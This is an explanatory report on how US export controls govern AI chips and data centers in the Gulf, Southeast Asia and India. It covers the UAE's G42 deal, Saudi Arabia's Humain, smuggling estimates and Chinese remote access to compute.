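# AI computing power in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India, and whether it serves the United States or China

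## What third-country compute is and how US export rules reach it

Third-country compute is the processing power of AI chips located outside the United States and China. People measure it by the number of chips, their operations per second, or the electric power of the sites that house them. The Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India host data centers that run on American AI chips, and developers there plan far larger ones. American cloud companies own some of these data centers, and local firms, a few of them with government money, own others. The tenants include Chinese companies that cannot freely buy the same chips at home.

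Where the chips go matters because there are not enough of them. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the buildout because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. For now, sending a chip to Johor or Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for data centers in the United States. The US government has some control over where a chip goes, even if the chip never enters the country.

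### Why American law follows the chip

American companies supply over 95% of the world's AI accelerators, according to an Oxford University analysis that the Croatian magazine Bug reports in *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60% of world AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But these companies mostly design chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading one, so a chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

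The United States has jurisdiction over such a chip through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. The rule covers nearly every chip above the control thresholds because building one is "extremely challenging without the use of U.S. technology, software, and tools", according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The version of the rule for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the regime in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in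 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies regardless of who designed the chip, so it can also cover chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Huawei's output is also small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts it at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in compute. A Gulf or Asian government that fell out with Washington would have no other large supplier.

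US export rules also continue to apply after a chip is delivered. They cover its reexport from one foreign country to another and its transfer to a new user or use within the same country. But they don't give Washington physical control of the hardware, so enforcement against an owner who illegally resells a server depends on someone noticing the sale.

BIS controls shipments mainly through export licenses, which give case-by-case permission to send a controlled item to a given place or user. BIS can attach conditions to a license and can revoke it. In January 2026, BIS made licenses possible for some chips bound for China itself, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers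 so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

A license exception is a standing permission. An exporter who meets the written conditions may ship without applying.

Whether an exporter needs either one depends largely on the destination's Country Group. The regulations sort destinations into these groups by how far Washington trusts them. Group A:5 holds close partners. The National Law Review (2026) counts 22 arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover national-security and missile-technology concerns, and have included several Gulf states. A country can be in more than one group, which has mattered for AI chips. A table of affected destinations in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) covers countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 only if they are not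 also in A:5 or A:6. Bahrain is among them. A country can therefore gain more from changing groups, as the UAE later did, than from any single license.

Two other tools apply regardless of country. The Entity List names foreign parties that nobody may sell controlled items to without a license, and end-use controls require a license based on how the buyer will use the item.

### How the rules measure a chip

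To write a threshold, BIS needs a number for how powerful a chip is. That number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in AI, counts as two operations because it contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually quote speeds that already count both, in which case TPP is the quoted speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

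Nvidia's H100, the standard reference point for AI chips, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, the figure the National Law Review uses. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in either mode, so a designer gains nothing by quoting the faster one.

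TPP adds up across chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 H100s, so a rack of 72 has a TPP of 2,592,000, or roughly 164 H100s. Researchers use a similar measure, the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that speed and measures derived from it don't fully capture a chip's usefulness, which also depends on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software.

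### The rules from October 2022 to May 2025

The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, required a license to export chips above set performance thresholds to China. They barely applied to third countries. Chip designers responded with products that fell just below the thresholds, and BIS concluded that some of them could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the thresholds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from November 17, extended the license requirement beyond China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute policy, singled out the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the countries affected. The rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

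The license rules mostly left out Southeast Asia. Companies in Singapore and some of its neighbors could buy advanced AI chips without a license for more than two years, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly treat the rental of computing time as an export for the tenant. Remote access, the use of chips in another company's data center over a network, therefore appeared legal. Afterward, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Heim said that AI chips differ from missiles because the user doesn't need to have them on site.

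The Biden administration's answer came in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, imposed a license requirement for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world and then carved out exceptions by country. There were three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, among them Japan, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom, were largely exempt, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) sets out.
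- About 120 countries faced caps on the quantity they could import. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and India all belonged here.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed states could get nothing.

For small orders from customers in the middle tier, a license exception allowed up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is 1,699 H100s, which matches the White House's "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". The big American cloud companies could get a general authorization if they kept no more than 50% of their AI computing power outside the United States and no more than 7% in any one country beyond the closest allies, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. The rule was meant to ration third-country compute as a whole,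 both to keep a large share of computing power in the United States and to prevent smuggling.

The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Exporters had 120 days to comply, and in May 2025, days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, as Morrison Foerster records in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The replacement came in November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of the rule and issued new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. For the eighteen months in between, the rule stayed on the books but was not enforced, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still held. Much of the capacity now in dispute in Southeast Asia was built during that time.

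### Five questions inside "whose compute is it?"

The dispute over renting shows why "Whose compute is it?" is too broad a question to ask about a data center. It combines at least five questions: who supplied the chips, who owns them, where they are, who rents them, and who can stop further supply or service.

In an invented case, a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys 10,000 Nvidia chips. An Emirati investment fund owns the company. A Chinese AI developer rents 7,000 of the chips through a broker in Singapore, and an American bank rents the rest. The supplier is American, the owner Emirati, the location Malaysian and the main user Chinese. Several parties can stop the arrangement. BIS can refuse the next shipment, Nvidia can withhold support, the Malaysian government can close the site, and the fund can decline to renew the lease.

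Calling this "Malaysian compute" is accurate about its location but little else. Writing about the AI supply chain in general, Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the territory where a firm has its headquarters from the territory where the activity takes place, and hold that neither alone establishes government control. In their survey of 47 countries and territories, Switzerland is linked to nine supply chain positions through firms headquartered there but hosts only one on its territory. Vietnam is linked to one position through its firms and hosts four.

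If Washington cuts off a country's supply of AI chips, the chips already there keep running, so the cutoff has little effect at first but a larger one after a year. Stanford HAI finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. If that pace continued, the share held by a country that received no new chips would fall by about 70% in twelve months, and its chips would become outdated. A cutoff would therefore matter much more to a government with a ten-year plan to become an AI hub than to a tenant who needs a great deal of compute this month.

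### How world compute divides

No census of AI chips exists. There are several partial counts, and each answers a different one of the five questions.

| What the count measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new AI compute ended up, 2022 to mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Where known GPU clusters stood, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
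| Who owned AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71%, five companies alone | part of the remaining 29% | part of the remaining 29% |

The figures for everyone else in the first two rows are what remains after subtraction.

The first row is the most recent and comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production, including the chips China makes for itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter and so a less certain source, reproduces a yearly breakdown in which the American share of new compute was 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If that is right, the rest of the world's share has been falling in the same period that Gulf and Asian governments made their largest announcements.

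Customs records are only as accurate as the declarations they are based on. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures differ by more than $3 billion, so at least one country's records are wrong.

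The second row counts supercomputers and large clusters that researchers could identify from public sources. Chinese operators disclose little, so the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same Epoch data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the academic paper behind the dataset, notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many of the systems are available through the cloud.

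The five companies in the third row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, held 63% in early 2024. The 71% understates American ownership because it omits smaller US cloud companies and developers such as xAI. Its similarity to the 72% in the first row is a coincidence. A Microsoft server in Johor is American in the ownership count but foreign in the customs count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that it tracks ownership, not usage, and that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use.

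The most important thing to know about third-country compute is who uses it, but this is also the hardest thing to measure. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 24% of China's computing capacity would come from remote access to data centers abroad by the end of the year, and that three-quarters of those centers were in Southeast Asia. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports these figures and the institute's caution that this capacity is hard to measure because neither data center owners nor their customers disclose much.

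ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents abroad. Subtracting the 24% rented abroad leaves roughly 2.1 million inside the country. That is close to the total of nearly 2 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of China's total. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the dates differ and Epoch's range for smuggling alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

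The 18% in the first row is also much larger than the share held by the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India, since it includes Europe, Japan, South Korea and all other third countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold around 11% of world compute by 2031. The swing share, meaning the part of world compute whose use could shift between the American and Chinese sides, must be smaller still, because much of the compute in those countries belongs to American companies or is in allied states.

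### Announced, under construction, operating

News reports usually measure third-country compute in gigawatts, but most of that capacity is only promised, and only operating sites provide any computing power. An announced site is a plan, perhaps backed by land or a power contract. A site under construction is further along, but in a country that needs export licenses, its halls may stand empty until BIS approves the chips.

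TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) ranks the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and gives China 400,000. The UAE figure cannot describe machines that exist, because Stanford HAI put the whole world's total at 17.1 million the following year. It probably includes planned capacity. Epoch AI's table of clusters lists 20 million H100-equivalents for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, and 2.5 million for the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE project, planned for 2029. Together they make up nearly all of TRG's figure. Stargate UAE is also part of the larger campus, so TRG appears to have counted some of the capacity twice.

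The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covers most of the AI chips sold by January 2026. Together, the chips it covers need a little over 10 gigawatts, and the Abu Dhabi campus alone would equal half of that.

The amount of compute a gigawatt can power also depends on the chips. The January 2026 figures work out to at most about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch's entry for Abu Dhabi assumes 4 million, because chips in 2030 should do more with the same power. Epoch calls the number a very rough estimate.

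### What a takeoff would change

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, largely because AI systems do AI research. "Super Intelligence (SI)", which now appears in US government documents, is a separate term. President Trump ordered agencies on September 29, 2026 to write SI in place of AI, as MeriTalk reports in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order gives SI the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the terms "SI chips" and "SI data centers" don't imply that the machines surpass humans.

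The split of compute would matter more in a takeoff than it does now. Today, both chips and skilled researchers limit AI research. Once AI systems do most of the research, a lab with twice the compute can run about twice as many AI researchers, or give each one larger experiments. Better systems then make the next round of research faster, so a lead in compute could grow into a larger lead in capability. The size of this effect is contested, since some research may depend on ideas or on experiments that take a fixed time.

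If the decisive period lasted only months, labs on both sides would have to rely on existing chips, because new chip factories take years to build. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs today, and a government or a high bidder might redirect some of it in an emergency. That reserve would include data centers already operating in third countries, but not those that have only been announced.

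The same chips would also add proportionally more to China's compute than to that of the United States. Five percentage points of world compute equal about half of what has ended up in China since 2022 and 7% of what has ended up in the United States.

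## The United Arab Emirates: from case-by-case licenses to favored status

In early 2025, companies needed a license from BIS to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. By July 2026, BIS had moved the UAE into the same Country Group as South Korea and many European states, and the country's main AI company could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license. The company's permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it.

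G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) in EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter. Core42 is G42's cloud and data center subsidiary. MGX is an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

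### G42's exit from Huawei

G42 used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, until it gave up both in 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year and took a board seat. Some of these details come from CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, a cryptocurrency site's summary of a Bloomberg report. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, also told EnterpriseAM that G42 had divested from Huawei.

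After the exit, G42 depended on American chips for nearly everything it planned to build. Microsoft, a G42 shareholder, had its own reason to want those chips delivered, because it was planning data centers in the UAE.

But the exit didn't win G42 unrestricted access to chips. Emirati officials led by Tahnoon lobbied for them during the last two years of the Biden administration, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. In September 2024, the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shares. Four months later, the AI Diffusion Rule still put the UAE in the middle tier and capped its chip imports.

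### The May 2025 framework and the first licenses

US policy changed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and semiconductors. They also announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a complex of data centers that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE was to get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

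Press reports at the time put the volume at up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The BIS rule that later implemented part of the framework contains no quantity, so the figure still rests on those reports.

The first large approval for G42 was much smaller. In late 2025, the Commerce Department cleared G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Until then, Washington had blocked major exports of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

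The GB300 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200. If it also has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, the 35,000 chips come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.5% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. The reported 500,000 chips a year would come to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents annually, or nearly 7% of that total.

American companies with projects in the UAE needed licenses as well. Approval could take months and often ran late, the Hindustan Times story notes.

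### What is running now

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster expected to cost $30 billion, is the first phase of the campus. G42 leads the campus project, and its partners on the cluster are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to come online before the end of the year. *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an article in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, describes that part as almost finished and quotes an executive at a state AI company who said that work never stopped during the war. Neither report describes any of the cluster as operating or gives the number of installed chips.

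As a rough estimate, the site's first 200 megawatts could hold up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, based on the previous section's world average of at most 1.5 million per gigawatt. G42's 35,000 chips would fill little more than a quarter of that capacity, and the fraction could be smaller because newer chips do more per watt. G42 and its partners needed more approvals to fill even this first part.

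Other data centers already operate in the UAE. Amazon had several there before Iranian strikes damaged two of them in March 2026, and a US official mentioned in February 2026 clusters that G42 owns and uses. But their total capacity can't be large compared with the plans. The whole Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data center capacity of all kinds, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM, and the finished campus would have five times as much.

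Core42's capacity in the United States is better documented. It is expanding a site at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Although an Emirati company runs this compute, no count of third-country compute would include it, because it is in the United States.

The UAE government and local businesses will probably be among the main users of Stargate UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). G42 also wants customers abroad, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has spoken of serving billions of users worldwide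 from Abu Dhabi, according to a company press release (G42, 2026).

The other 4 gigawatts are still at the planning stage. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the strikes had led officials to favor a network of sites across the country over a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, the original plan. G42 replied that the work was progressing as planned.

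### The July 2026 rule, step by step

BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register published the rule four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

BIS first moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. The UAE had been in D:3 because of chemical and biological weapons concerns, and its D:4 listing was the reason AI chips sent there needed a license. Either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have been enough to exempt the whole country from the chip license requirement.

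BIS then reinstated the requirement for the UAE by name. It used different methods for two classes of chip, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. For a band of less powerful chips, BIS amended the regulation to name the UAE. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations, and BIS said in the introduction to the new rule that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE, except when the chips go to parties it has approved.

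The rule mainly benefits the approved parties, and they don't all get the same terms. Some can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Exception STA | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
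| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to favor its license applications | No | None stated |
| All other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | None stated |

The rule sets no quantity limit for approved parties. In nine months, G42's allowance went from 35,000 chips to as many as it could find and pay for.

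A shipment can go without a license only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, but the purchaser and any middleman need not be. If G42 ordered servers for an unlisted Dubai bank to run itself, the shipment would need a license. It is less clear whether one would be needed if the bank only rented time on G42's servers, because the bank would never possess the chips and the UAE rule doesn't mention renting. BIS addressed renting by Chinese customers in a separate rule in November 2026.

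Approval also doesn't override end-use controls or the Entity List.

BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications for semiconductors and servers that involve the fund MGX. MGX or its suppliers must still apply, and BIS can still refuse.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. But according to the National Law Review, BIS has not explained what a request should contain, and the regulation the agency cites doesn't address such requests.

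BIS expects the changes to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips.

The new status is only slightly more secure than a license. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment, and BIS used that exemption here. BIS could remove the UAE from the A:5 list, or shorten the list of approved parties, just as quickly.

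### The demand that G42 become American

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. It did not define "U.S. companies". Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it.

The text is also unclear about what G42 would gain by complying. The introduction to the rule suggests that a company that becomes American in time doesn't need to apply. But a note to the list of approved parties states that the authorization "shall automatically expire" on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for companies that have become American. Under that wording, G42 would still need BIS to act after a sale.

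According to EnterpriseAM, the demand could mean that G42 only has to incorporate in a US state, or that it has to sell a majority of its shares to an American company. G42 might also put its most sensitive operations under American control, with a separate board. Park adds that it might move its headquarters. Incorporation is mostly paperwork, while a majority sale would take control of the company away from Tahnoon.

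Emirati officials have indicated that they might go that far. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American investors. In September, G42 held preliminary talks about bringing in American companies as majority owners. *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), adds that a new entity in the United States was another option and that G42 had made no final decision. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to extend its present status instead of restructuring the company.

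If G42 were sold to American owners, it would lose part of its business. The company offers governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal and political control. Under American law, investigators with a warrant can make a US company hand over data stored anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

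Washington may have several motives. The deadline gives BIS a chance to withdraw if American technology reaches China, and gives US negotiators something to trade in talks about Emirati investment. The administration may also want a share of G42, since it took a stake in Intel and obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of that company's sale to Nippon Steel. The UAE has some leverage too, because Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose if G42's supply stopped, and Emirati funds help finance OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

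If the approval lapsed, new chips for G42 would need licenses again, as they did before July 2026. The eight American companies have no deadline, so they could keep importing chips for their own use, but they would lose the exemption for any shipment in which G42 was the recipient or an end user. The effect at a shared site such as Stargate UAE would therefore depend on who takes delivery of the servers and who runs them, which is unclear from public accounts of the project.

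### Published and reported conditions

The published rule includes the list of approved parties, the April deadline and the remaining end-use controls. Most of what the UAE promised in return is known only from summaries and press reports.

The promise to invest is the least specific. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, says the chip approvals are subject to a renewed Emirati commitment to make "matching investments" in AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS wrote that access for the UAE would not compromise the American buildout, but its rule sets no ratio, deadline or penalty for the investments. It is also unclear how a match would be measured. If it were measured by power capacity, Core42's two American sites would total 80 megawatts once the expansion is finished, compared with 200 megawatts in the first part of Stargate UAE. If it were measured in dollars, MGX's investments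 in American AI companies might count.

Reuters reported the promise to cut AI ties with China, but the published rule refers only in general terms to the UAE's commitment to effective export controls.

The press also reported in May 2025 that most of the chips would go to American operators and a smaller share to G42. The rule does not specify such a split. The Commerce Department did announce a split for Qatar in November 2026, with up to 200,000 of 300,000 chips for data centers owned by American companies.

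Government does only part of the security checking. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling. In February 2026, G42 announced its own system to protect American chips. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the company would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. American policymakers would then have "total transparency" into whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026).

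That system could show who uses the chips, which is the most important thing to know about the site. But it is voluntary, and G42 said it intended to develop the system, not that it had done so. The July rule doesn't make G42's approval depend on it.

The UAE also made a broader political commitment in November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and other members of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and illicit transfer is a shared task, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The Emirati newspaper's account mentions no inspections or penalties.

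### The case for the deal

The US government's main argument is that the UAE has proved itself as an ally. In the rule, BIS cites the defense partnership and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE had lobbied against the war but joined after Iran attacked it. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Hindustan Times. After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House directly for a better export status. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

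Another argument for the rule is that it creates revenue opportunities for American companies, especially technology firms (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in January 2026 that the United States needs trusted partners that can supply gigawatts of power and will run AI on American technology. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the Gulf as part of "America's global compute footprint", able to serve regions that data centers in the United States can't reach as well.

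Microsoft and Nvidia made a related argument against the Biden administration's controls, saying that allies who couldn't buy American chips would turn to China. For the next few years, this argument is weaker than it sounds because Huawei makes too few chips to supply a 5-gigawatt campus. It would become stronger if Chinese production grew.

### The case against

Critics begin with G42's history in China. G42 has cut ties with Huawei and ByteDance, but Park told EnterpriseAM that Emirati state funds, including Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, still invest in China. Mubadala is also a shareholder in G42. The people who finance Emirati AI therefore have interests in both the United States and China, although these investments don't give any Chinese company access to chips.

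Helberg answered that the UAE had worked to address American concerns whenever Washington raised a transaction involving China. He added that the same worries apply to most US partners, including Canada. His answer covers past cases that Washington knew about, so it doesn't show whether Washington would notice a new one.

The second objection concerns the security of the data centers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't "necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". The airstrikes are good evidence of which side the government is on, but they are little evidence of how well G42 screens its customers or protects its servers.

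China could get access to the chips in two ways. Someone could remove servers and ship them out, which would be hard to hide on a large scale at a site with several American partners. Or a Chinese company could rent the chips where they stand, perhaps through a front company. Critics of the July rule fear such rentals, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). A rental leaves no shipment for a customs officer to find, so preventing one depends heavily on G42's customer checks. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and that his company maintains the new status will strengthen AI security.

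Others would object even if no chips were diverted, because they question whether so much computing power should be outside the United States at all. The chip shortage adds to this concern. The promise of matching investment is meant to address it, but money for an American data center doesn't produce more chips in the short run.

### The World Liberty Financial stake

The conflict-of-interest dispute concerns Tahnoon, who controls G42 and led the Emirati push for chips. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started, for $500 million. The president later reported $263 million in income from the sale, one of the largest items in his 2025 earnings, according to the Hindustan Times.

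Democrats in Congress argue that the payment may have bought access to chips. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

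The investment came four months before the May 2025 framework and eighteen months before the rule. That timing fits the accusation but doesn't prove that the investment was made in exchange for chips. Tahnoon had been asking for chips since the Biden years, and the war gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. Kessler's reply covers only his own conversations, so it doesn't rule out that others discussed the two matters together. It is certain, though, that Tahnoon, who controls G42, helped arrange a deal that paid the president, and that the president's administration then decided on G42's access to chips.

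The dispute could affect chip supply even if nobody proves a link. Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. G42's approval comes up for renewal five months after the vote. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that the political debate might shift if Democrats took the House, but he found a complete reversal hard to imagine because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

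## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: access that rests on revocable licenses

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department gave Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, the same permission to buy American chips that it gave G42. Eight months later, the department let G42 buy them without a license, but Humain still needs one. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, compared with the 5 planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

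### Humain's owners and money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, and its chief executive is Tareq Amin, who used to run the Japanese phone company Rakuten Mobile. Humain builds data centers, rents out computing power and develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM.

The Saudi oil company Aramco has owned 49% of Humain since November 1, 2026, and the PIF owns the other 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with some of its own AI and computing assets. It also plans to use Humain's services across its operations, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026).

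That cash covers very little of the plan. Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, and at that price 3 gigawatts would cost about $90 billion. Humain intends to sign customers first, then use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors. In November 2026 it also secured up to $667 million from the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Part of the money will buy chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The rest pays for substations and grid connections sized for up to 1 gigawatt, far more than those chips need.

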